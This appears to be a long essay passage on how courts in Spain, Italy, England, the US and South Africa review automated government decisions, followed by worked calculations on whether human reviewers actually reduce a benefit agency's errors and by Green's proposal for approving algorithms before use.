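Civio, a Spanish non-profit organisation that monitors public institutions, did get the code for BOSCO, a government program that checks whether applicants qualify for Spain's electricity discount for vulnerable consumers. The electricity company enters an applicant's details and has to follow the green or red flag that BOSCO returns. Applicants learn the reasons for the result only when the program can't complete its check. Civio reported in 2019 that errors in BOSCO kept eligible people from getting the discount, according to its *Towards transparency of automated decisions*. In court, it said that the program had wrongly rejected widows and required large families to give a form of consent that wasn't in the rules.

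Spain's transparency council let Civio have the technical documents but not the source code, and two courts upheld the refusal. The Supreme Court overturned it on 11 September 2025 in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (Tribunal Supremo, 2025). The court accepted that copyright protects the program. But copyright exists mainly to reward creators and help them recover their investment, and that purpose matters much less when the state writes a program to perform a public task.

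The government also argued that publishing the code would make any security weakness more dangerous. The judges replied that this is true of all software, so if it were enough to justify secrecy, nobody could ever obtain the code of a public program. They added that outside scrutiny can help find weaknesses early. They suggested that the state could limit misuse by forbidding Civio to pass the code on.

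The Tribunal Supremo found that a description of what BOSCO was supposed to do was not enough, because only the code would show whether the program followed the regulations. This reasoning suits BOSCO because the program translates legal conditions into instructions. It would help less with the housing agency's model, because the code that runs a trained model may do little to explain why a claimant scored 74. Her lawyers would also need the model's fitted values, her inputs and probably the results of any tests.

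Almost seven years after Civio complained to the transparency council, the court ruled only that Civio could see the code. It did not rule on whether BOSCO had wrongly rejected anyone, and no rejected household got a discount as a direct result. Still, a lawyer for such a household can now argue that the rejection needs more explanation than a red flag.

### The Italian teachers

Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, went further in a case about teachers. Under a national recruitment plan, an algorithm assigned newly hired teachers to schools across the country. It sent some of them far from home, to posts they hadn't asked for, while teachers ranked below them got the posts they wanted, and nobody could explain why.

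In judgment no. 2270 of 8 April 2019, the Council of State approved of automating routine decisions of this sort. But it treated the algorithm as an administrative rule written in technical form, which must be "knowable" like any other rule. People must be able to find out who made it and how, which data it uses and which priorities it applies. The authority must also explain the formula in terms that a citizen and a judge can understand, so that the judge can review all of it. The court upheld the teachers' appeal because it was impossible to understand how the algorithm had assigned the posts, which was itself a defect in the procedure.

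This rule helps claimants a great deal. The teachers didn't have to find the faulty line of code or prove which post each of them should have had. If the same rule applied to the housing agency, the warehouse worker could win by showing that nobody at the agency could explain her score.

In judgment no. 8472 of December 2019, which also concerned teachers, the Council of State no longer limited automation to routine decisions. It required that a person be able to check the algorithm's decision and confirm or reject it. It also held that companies supplying such software to the state can't rely on confidentiality, because they accept the need for transparency when they supply it for public use. An agency can prepare for a rule like this by writing a right to disclose the software's logic into its contract with the supplier.

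### Did the agency give up its discretion?

English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, so a claimant can't rely only on the decision being inexplicable. She needs a recognised ground of challenge. Lord Sales would first ask whether the authority had the power to automate the decision. If Parliament gave the decision to a particular official, the power to delegate it to a colleague doesn't necessarily include the power to delegate it to a program.

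If an official was involved, the claimant may be able to argue that the official gave up their discretion, which English lawyers call "fettering". Lord Sales and *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) both cite a 1970 case in which the planning minister refused to let a company dig for gravel on farmland unless the agriculture minister dropped his objection. The court quashed the refusal because the planning minister had in effect let his colleague decide. A reviewer who confirms every refusal with a score above 70 lets the software decide in much the same way.

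An authority may still follow a general policy if it will listen to anyone with a reason for an exception. Lord Sales thinks an authority can lawfully use software if the official really oversees the decision, has the authority and competence to change it, and has considered all the relevant data. His view is close to the European guidelines on meaningful involvement, but he gave it in a lecture, so it doesn't bind other judges.

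The argument that a reviewer gave up their discretion works only where the law gives the reviewer a choice. If the statute defines income as whatever an employer pays in a month, the reviewer has no discretion to give up, and a worker challenging the decision would do better to argue about what "income" means.

### Did it consider the right things?

A decision can also be unlawful because the official ignored something the law required them to consider, or considered something they should have left out. For example, a reviewer who looks only at the score may overlook the payslips. Using a score for the wrong purpose can be unlawful too. The housing agency's score estimates whether someone is entitled to the benefit, so it isn't evidence that she lied on the form.

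Lord Sales suggests that judges ask whether the official considered how the inputs relate to the decision, how accurate the system is in everyday use, how much weight to give to facts outside the system, and how uncertain the link between the inputs and the prediction is. Most reviewers couldn't answer all these questions about a single claim. The agency could answer them once for the whole system and give its reviewers a short summary, as long as it updates the summary when the software changes.

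### Did it find out enough? The Tameside duty

In the 1970s, the council in Tameside, near Manchester, agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensive schools. After an election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools. It then had to select pupils before the school year began, and teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education minister thought the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the original plan. The House of Lords ruled against him.

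Lord Diplock, one of the judges, considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. English lawyers now call the second requirement the *Tameside* duty. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but hadn't found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

The duty is hard to enforce because an authority largely decides for itself how far to inquire, as Samiul Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*. A court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought that it knew enough. In a 2014 case about where to rebury King Richard III, the court held that an inquiry can be sensible or desirable without being legally necessary.

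Even so, the warehouse worker has a good argument. The agency's own screen showed two incomes that differed by €2,700. In an earlier example, 900 of the month's refusals involved conflicting records. At seven minutes a phone call, checking them all would take 105 hours, which is less than the time one reviewer has for case files each month. The agency would have to explain why it was reasonable to refuse 900 people without making those calls.

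Samiul Huq wants the duty to cover the software too, so that an official who relies heavily on a recommendation should have reasonable grounds for thinking the system is suitable and reliable. This matters most when a person is meaningfully involved, because the UK's rights to human intervention and to contest an automated decision then don't apply. The duty can also extend to the quality of the data. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* warns that an authority may struggle to defend its decision if it can't explain where its key inputs came from or how good they are.

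The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that the usual standard of review is strict enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer review when fundamental rights are threatened. Samiul Huq replies that the usual standard can adapt, because the more officials rely on a system, the more they need to know about it. The choice of standard probably makes little difference to an agency that never tested its software, since it should lose under either. It matters more to an agency that ran a single weak test, which might satisfy the usual standard but not Craig's.

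*The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) reports that a recent judgment suggests the Home Secretary must inquire more thoroughly in some immigration detention cases than lawyers had thought. Those cases concern a person's liberty, so a claimant refused housing benefit can't assume that a court would be equally strict in her case.

The duty may even apply to information that the agency has chosen not to collect. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* examines the duty, together with equality law, as a way to challenge decisions that lead to missing data. An agency that never records whether refused claimants are immigrants can't find out whether its software treats immigrants worse.

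### Proving the fault

Kazim and Tomlinson wrote in 2023 that English courts had not yet applied these grounds to automation bias. They advise separating claims that require proof of automation bias from claims that don't. If the reviewer never considered the payslips, the claimant can win on that basis without showing why the reviewer didn't consider them. But if she argues that the agency's staff have come to depend on the software, she needs evidence of how they generally make decisions.

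Suppose the agency discloses that its reviewers overrode only 20 of 2,000 refusals last month, and an independent audit of the software's output indicates that about 500 of the refusals were wrong. Even if all 20 overrides were correct, the reviewers missed about 480 errors. That is strong evidence of poor review, but it doesn't prove automation bias, because the reviewers may not have had time to open the files. Kazim and Tomlinson point out that a claimant can't count on the government to collect such data in enough detail, or to publish them.

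Proving that a whole system is unlawful is harder still. In a 2021 case, the UK Supreme Court held that a policy is unlawful if it requires officials to handle a material and identifiable number of cases unlawfully. The judges did not want courts to estimate statistically whether a policy creates too much risk of unfairness. Under that test, the back-pay rule should be easier to challenge than a model that wrongly refuses a quarter of people in no obvious pattern, because the rule affects a group that anyone can identify in advance. That is unfortunate, because the model may harm far more people.

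Lord Sales proposes moving some of the burden to the authority. If there are signs of a systemic fault, the authority should have to explain how the system works and what results it produces, because only the authority has that information. Courts already do something similar when they draw conclusions against a party that could have called a witness and didn't. Moving the burden would also correct some of the imbalance that the Horizon prosecutions exposed.

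### *State v. Loomis*

The Wisconsin Supreme Court was much more willing to accept secrecy. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting in which he denied taking part. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned them when ruling out probation. Loomis argued that he couldn't check the scores because COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, kept its method secret, and that they described groups of offenders rather than him individually. He also objected that COMPAS took his sex into account.

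In 2016 the court rejected all three arguments. It noted that the scores were based largely on his own answers and his public criminal record, so he could check that the inputs were correct. The sentence could still be individualized as long as the judge had other information and the discretion to disagree with the scores. The court accepted the use of sex because it made the predictions more accurate.

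However, the court barred judges from using the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and required them to explain which other factors support the sentence. Reports that contain the score must include a warning to judges that its method is secret, that it relies on group data and that some studies have questioned whether it wrongly rates minority offenders as higher risk.

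People challenging an automated decision need to be able to check how the system used the inputs, as well as whether the inputs were correct. Loomis could have confirmed every answer on the questionnaire without learning whether any of them was given far too much weight. The Italian judges would probably have asked for the method, and the EU Court now gives people subject to solely automated decisions a right to an explanation of how the system used their data.

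The reliance on discretion is even weaker. The sentencing judge said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, but people don't always notice how a number has influenced them. Lord Sales says English courts are wary of reasons that officials supply after someone has challenged their decision. Courts would be sensible to treat a judge's later explanation with the same caution.

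Judges in other cases may see the score too. A tribunal that decides the warehouse worker's claim afresh will probably find the score of 74 in the agency's papers. It could ask for a copy of the file without the score and read that first. A judge in judicial review can't avoid seeing the score, because the case may be about its use.

### What the court can order

If the worker wins a judicial review, the court will usually quash the refusal and tell the agency to decide again. The court can deny her a remedy if it is highly likely that a lawful process would have led to much the same result. An agency that lost because nobody read the payslips might therefore try to show that she didn't qualify anyway.

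Past decisions by the software make the remedy more difficult. If it has wrongly refused 500 people a month for 18 months, there may be 9,000 wrong refusals to correct. Lord Sales notes that English judges have said the law must be obeyed even if chaos results, but he found it hard to identify a case in which a court had made an order it really expected to cause chaos. Several courts have refused a remedy partly because of the disruption it would cause.

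He suggests orders that do justice to the claimant, keep a generally effective system in place, and give the authority time to correct it. Since 2022, English courts have been able to postpone the effect of quashing a decision. For example, a court could give the agency three months to replace the back-pay rule. The delay would be fair only if the agency stopped refusing people under the rule in the meantime.

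### Cost and expertise

Few people can afford to bring such a case alone. If an expert charges €10,000 to examine the software, that is almost 17 months of a €600 monthly benefit, before any lawyer's fee. A claimant who loses may also have to pay the agency's costs. If 50 claimants share the expert, each pays €200. The Administrative Court has no formal process for grouping claims about the same algorithm, so Lord Sales recommends that courts and lawyers look for cases with a common fault, so that the court can hear them together or choose one as a pilot.

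Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, also reports that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. These models can help a claimant write a clear appeal for free, but she may wait longer for someone to read it.

Judges may not understand the evidence when they get it. One of the Wisconsin judges, Shirley Abrahamson, wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. Yet the court had refused Northpointe's request to submit a brief. Lord Sales has suggested an expert commission to which courts could refer possible systemic faults. This seems a better use of public money than having each claimant hire an expert to study the same program.

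### How courts change whole systems

A single successful claim can still achieve what hundreds of individual objections can't. In 2020 the English Court of Appeal ruled on campaigner Ed Bridges's challenge to South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. The UK Human Rights Blog reports that the court found the force lacked a sufficient legal framework and had not met its equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their actions affect different groups. Bridges didn't have to prove that the software was biased by race or sex, because the force had never properly checked, and the court did not accept the manufacturer's secrecy as an excuse.

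Claimants with little access to the software should look for ways to argue that the authority failed to investigate a risk, since this is much easier to show than what an investigation would have found. The ruling also requires other police forces to check their own systems, even if nobody sues them.

Sometimes an authority concedes before the court gives judgment. The Home Office used a "visa streaming" tool to give visa applicants risk ratings. After the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants challenged it in court, the department agreed in 2020 to stop using it. The settlement ended the tool's use for all applicants, but it left no ruling that they could cite in a challenge to a later system.

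South Africa's High Court found the automated vetting for the Social Relief of Distress grant unconstitutional and invalid, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a campaign group, brought the case, so no individual applicant had to sue alone. The government appealed, and as of August 2026 the Supreme Court of Appeal had not heard the case.

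Legislation could make such cases less dependent on determined campaigners. Local Government Lawyer reports that the Law Commission has put public sector automated decisions on its list of new projects for England and Wales. The Commission could propose a duty to explain automated decisions, a longer deadline for challenging them and a procedure for group claims. Until Parliament acts, the warehouse worker should probably appeal to the tribunal for her rent and give her papers to an organisation that can challenge the rule.

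## Testing whether a review arrangement works

An agency can win in court even if its reviewers make its decisions worse. To find out whether the reviewers help, the agency has to measure two rates: the share of the software's wrong outputs that they override (h, for "hits") and the share of its correct outputs that they override (f, for "false alarms").

Let p be the share of the software's outputs that are wrong. If a decision can go only two ways, such as paying or refusing, review reduces errors only if

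p × h > (1 − p) × f

The left side is the share of all decisions that reviewers correct, and the right side is the share they spoil.

The housing agency's software gets 800 of its 10,000 decisions wrong, so p is 8%. Suppose h is 50% and f is 5%. The reviewers correct 400 errors, but they also override 5% of the 9,200 right decisions, which adds 460 errors. That leaves 860 errors, 60 more than without review. To break even, the reviewers would need an f of 400 ÷ 9,200, or about 4.3%.

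The result looks worse still if we separate refusals from payments and apply the same two rates to both:

| | Before review | Corrected | Added | After review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 500 | 250 | 385 | 635 |
| Wrong payments | 300 | 150 | 75 | 225 |
| Total | 800 | 400 | 460 | 860 |

The 385 added refusals went to people the software would correctly have paid. If the same reviewers checked only the refusals, they would correct 250 errors and add 75, leaving 625 errors. One refusal in four is wrong, so the reviewers could override almost 17% of the correct refusals before they added more errors than they corrected. For correct payments, the limit is about 1.9%.

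Better software makes the condition harder to meet. If the overall error rate fell to 2% and h stayed at 50%, the break-even f would be about 1%. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026) reports that even untrained reviewers caught many false matches by commercial systems, but that stricter settings left fewer false matches, which were harder to detect. Reviewers' success also varied between algorithms of similar accuracy. An agency should therefore test its reviewers with the software they use, and test them again when it changes.

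### Errors in each group

Suppose 400 of the 800 errors affect 2,000 immigrant claimants and the other 400 affect 8,000 native-born claimants. The error rates are 20% and 5%. If review halves the errors in both groups, the rates fall to 10% and 2.5%, and immigrants are still four times as likely to get a wrong decision. The reviewers' hit rate is the same for both groups, so comparing hit rates would not reveal this disparity. To bring the immigrants' error rate down to 2.5% as well, reviewers would have to correct 350 of the 400 errors in that group.

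False alarms can make the gap look better than it is. If f is 5% in both groups, the final error rates are 14% for immigrants and 7.25% for native-born claimants. The ratio falls from four to about two, partly because reviewers made decisions worse for native-born claimants. The agency should therefore publish h, f and the final error rate for each group.

### Ability and caution

Signal detection theory, which began as a way to study how people detect faint signals such as sounds, separates two things that affect both h and f. Sensitivity is how well a reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones. The criterion is how much evidence the reviewer wants before overriding. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs. The formulas are short:

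- Sensitivity: d′ = z(h) − z(f)
- Criterion: c = −½ × [z(h) + z(f)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes −1.64. The agency's reviewers have a d′ of 1.64 and a c of 0.82. A positive c means that they lean towards leaving the output alone. Three teams with the same sensitivity but different criteria would get very different results:

| Team | h | f | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left | Share of decisions overridden |
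|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 20% | 0.64% | 160 | 59 | 699 | 2.2% |
| Moderate | 50% | 5% | 400 | 460 | 860 | 8.6% |
| Suspicious | 80% | 21.1% | 640 | 1,941 | 2,101 | 25.8% |

Only the reluctant team reduces errors. The software produces 11.5 right outputs for every wrong one, so a reviewer should override it only if the evidence is more than 11.5 times as likely to appear when the software is wrong as when it is right. For refusals, the threshold is three times. It falls to one and a half times if the agency considers a wrong refusal twice as bad as a wrong payment.

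Reviewers who look for discrimination can also become more suspicious without getting better at detecting it. In *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026) taught people a rule for who deserved a pay rise, then asked them to flag decisions that might be biased. Some decisions broke the rule and others followed it, so the researchers could measure both sensitivity (how well participants told the two apart) and the criterion (how readily they flagged a decision). Participants' expectations about who is typically a victim shifted their criterion. Whether the decision harmed the employee had a large effect on the criterion but only a small one on sensitivity. A benefits reviewer might suspect a refusal more readily than a payment, and never notice that the software is too generous to one group.

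### Why a low override rate proves nothing by itself

The reluctant team overrides 2.2% of decisions, which an outsider could easily mistake for rubber-stamping because a team that never opens a file could produce the same figure. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. If the system was right 95% of the time, this could mean that officers corrected every mistake, or that they overrode only correct recommendations and doubled the number of errors.

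Baum and Laux point out that someone who watches and deliberately does not intervene may provide real oversight, because they would have stopped a bad output. Some official guidance still treats very frequent agreement with the system as a sign that decisions are solely automated. Green objects that asking for more overrides doesn't help if people override badly. At the housing agency, reviewers who met an 8% override target by picking claims at random would correct 64 errors and introduce 736 new ones.

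A low rate is still a good reason to investigate, particularly if other evidence suggests that the software is often wrong.

### Measuring the two rates

The agency can start by checking the overrides. When a decision can go only two ways, review reduces errors if more than half of the overrides are right. Only 400 of the agency's 860 overrides, or 47%, are right. Checking all 860 at 14 minutes each would take about 200 hours. The check would show whether review corrects more errors than it introduces, but not how many errors the reviewers missed.

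The agency can estimate both h and f by putting cases with known answers in the queue. Airports test X-ray screeners this way. Software inserts fictional threats into the images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught or missed one. The housing agency could take old claims that it has fully investigated, change the names, and attach right scores to some and wrong scores to others. It would need someone to play the employer in case a reviewer phones. *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), suggests a version of this called "mystery shopping", which uses deliberately misleading information.

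The test cases must include correct outputs that look wrong, such as a sudden jump in pay that turns out to be permanent. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) warns that counting only the errors caught rewards suspicion and would give full marks to a reviewer who overrode everything. It also describes a correction for small numbers, which adds half a case to the errors caught and one case to the total number of errors. A reviewer who catches four errors out of four then scores 90%, which is more believable than 100%.

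Even a balanced test can overstate how many errors reviewers catch. According to *Counting the Bandages* (2026), planted errors can have this effect, and people tend to miss things that rarely occur. If half the test cases are wrong, reviewers may become more alert than they are in their usual work. The agency should keep the share of errors close to the real 8%, but then 250 test cases contain only 20 wrong outputs. If reviewers catch 10 of the 20, the true h could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The agency will need to combine several months of results to draw conclusions about the team, and more to judge any one reviewer.

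Blind second decisions test the review on real claims. A second official decides the same case without seeing the score or the first reviewer's decision, and a third official investigates if the two disagree. The third official should also check some cases where the two agree, in case both made the same mistake.

Some decisions have no single right answer, such as whether a funeral justifies an exception to the income limit. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, tests instead whether different scores lead to different decisions about the same person. The agency could give all its reviewers the same file, but show half of them a score of 40 and the other half a score of 74. If those who see 40 usually grant the exception and those who see 74 usually refuse it, the agency knows that the score is determining the outcome, even though nobody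 can say which half is right.

The agency also needs to check cases that the software did not flag. In a random sample of 400 of the 8,000 payments, it would expect to find about 15 wrong ones, which would suggest a total of roughly 180 to 490. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this kind of review for the main US food assistance programme. When the researchers assumed that the AI detected fewer errors, reviewing only the cases it flagged brought 17 jurisdictions to the target error rate. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised the number to 25. Flagged cases got no further review under the combined approach, so any error that staff failed to correct remained. A good sample should therefore include cases that a reviewer has supposedly corrected.

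Sampling may also show that some cases don't need review. *Counting the Bandages* gives a rule of thumb for how many cases must be checked without finding an error, which is three divided by the highest acceptable error rate. The paper applies this to briefs drafted by AI, where skipping review made sense if fewer than 4.5% were wrong. That required about 67 checks without an error, and the researchers had 140. An agency that would accept a 1% error rate needs about 300, which is 70 hours of work at 14 minutes per case.

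### When the review fails

The next step depends on why reviewers missed the errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes whether overseers have the relevant information, whether they notice it and how they interpret it. Training won't help if the payslips aren't on the screen. If reviewers have good evidence but override the software too readily, the agency could require them to name the document that contradicts it. If that cut f from 5% to 2% without affecting h, the remaining errors would fall from 860 to 584.

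The agency can also change the advice. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested AI assistance for people who report illegal online content and have to choose which law it breaks. When the AI was wrong, they were 28 percentage points more accurate with "evaluative" assistance, which sets out evidence for and against the options, than with a conventional recommendation and explanation.

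A more radical redesign has the person and the AI decide independently, with a second person breaking any tie. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. People who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong, so they were poor at telling good advice from bad. The researchers calculated that the redesign would raise accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points.

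The housing agency should be wary of this result. The AI was right 77% of the time, and the gain came from following it more often. When the AI was wrong, the tiebreaker arrangement was about 12 percentage points less accurate than showing people the advice. An agency that employs reviewers to protect claimants from the software's mistakes might therefore protect them less well, even if more of its decisions were correct overall. The housing agency would also need a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, if its staff disagreed with the software as often as people did in those datasets. For 2,000 refusals, that means one or two more reviewers.

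If redesign doesn't work, the agency can narrow what the software does, for example by letting it approve claims but sending every possible refusal to an official who decides without a score. If the software is too unreliable even for that, the agency should stop using it. This is easier if the agency has kept a manual process ready, as the ICO recommends.

Removing the reviewer is sometimes right too. The agency's moderate team makes more errors than the software alone, and its checks of payments cause most of the harm. Stopping those checks would help claimants, if the law permits automated payments. But ending the checks on refusals would leave 250 more people a month wrongly refused and deny people a hearing before a refusal takes effect.

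### Green's institutional oversight

Green wants agencies to settle these questions before they adopt an algorithm. Under his proposal, which he calls institutional oversight, an agency that wanted to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions would have to write a report justifying both the algorithm and the human oversight. It could adopt the algorithm only after the public or an elected body had reviewed and approved the report.

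The report would first explain why the algorithm should be used in the decision. Green would ban some uses however accurate they are, and gives police facial recognition as an example. For other uses, whether the algorithm is appropriate depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm has passed rigorous tests for the task and is open to inspection, and must meet a higher standard when the stakes are higher.

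| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only people decide, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people decide, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit | Only people decide |

Comparing a verified income with a limit belongs in the left column, and the funeral exception belongs in the right. One benefit claim can involve both, so the agency may have to split the decision into parts before using the table.

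The report would then have to show that people can oversee the algorithm. Developers would begin with quick experiments on laypeople to find problems and test remedies, then study practitioners in a laboratory. The agency could adopt the system only if these tests suggested that it would improve decisions and that staff could do what the agency expected of them. Afterwards, the agency would keep monitoring, for example by comparing overrides across racial groups. Green puts the burden of proof on the agency because he thinks oversight should be assumed not to work until someone shows that it does. In 2022, he knew of no policy that required such tests in advance.

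For approval, he suggests adapting existing procedures. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments must publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use, discuss it at a public meeting and get the city council's consent. State and federal agencies could follow the American "notice-and-comment" procedure. Under it, an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments and explains how the final version responds to them, and courts often check whether the agency has done so.

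After a wrongful refusal, investigators would then question the leaders who adopted the system before they questioned the reviewer.

### Cost, delay and weak public scrutiny

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, note that testing people requires specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction, that results from one setting may not apply in another, and that nobody knows how often to repeat the tests. Checklists are cheaper, but an agency can tick "has a stop button" and "staff know about automation bias" even if its reviewers never catch an error. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, with tests where a checklist leaves doubt. For high-stakes decisions, it seems better to use the checklist only to reject bad arrangements early, since no experiment is needed when, for example, reviewers have no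 authority to override the system.

Green answers the objection about cost by saying that the requirement covers only high-stakes uses and starts with cheap experiments. The housing agency could test its four reviewers by giving each of them 250 cases with known answers. This would take 233 hours in total, only about 4% of the reviewers' casework time for a year, and could show that their review adds 720 errors a year.

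Langer and colleagues also warn that some aims, such as fairness, have several definitions that no system can satisfy at once. Without concrete standards, an organisation can later defend almost any arrangement as the best possible. The agency can choose its measures and write down a pass mark before it sees the results, even though it can't resolve the dispute about fairness.

Delay can harm people as well. Suppose officials working without software make 1,000 errors a month and a good new system would make 700. Six months of testing and hearings would result in 1,800 avoidable errors. The agency can shorten the wait by running the software on current claims without showing anyone the results, which would also supply much of the evidence for its report. It should not skip the test just because it expects the system to be good, since Michigan's agency presumably expected the same of MiDAS.

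The objection about public scrutiny is harder to answer, and Green concedes that involving the public properly is still an open challenge. Few people read technical reports, and a software supplier can pay someone to write comments, which most benefit claimants can't afford to do. Elected bodies also approve harsh systems, and the Dutch parliamentary inquiry into the childcare benefits affair concluded that parliament itself had failed.

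A council could fix some of this by paying for a claimants' organisation to hire its own expert, and by requiring the agency to put its error rates before and after review on one page. It could also set a time limit on its approval of the system. The EDPS describes a proposal by Johann Laux to limit overseers' terms so that they don't grow too close to the institutions they check, and limiting approval would be useful for a similar reason. If the housing agency had to return after two years with measured results, a councillor with no technical training could ask why 135 more people a month were wrongly refused after the review than before it.
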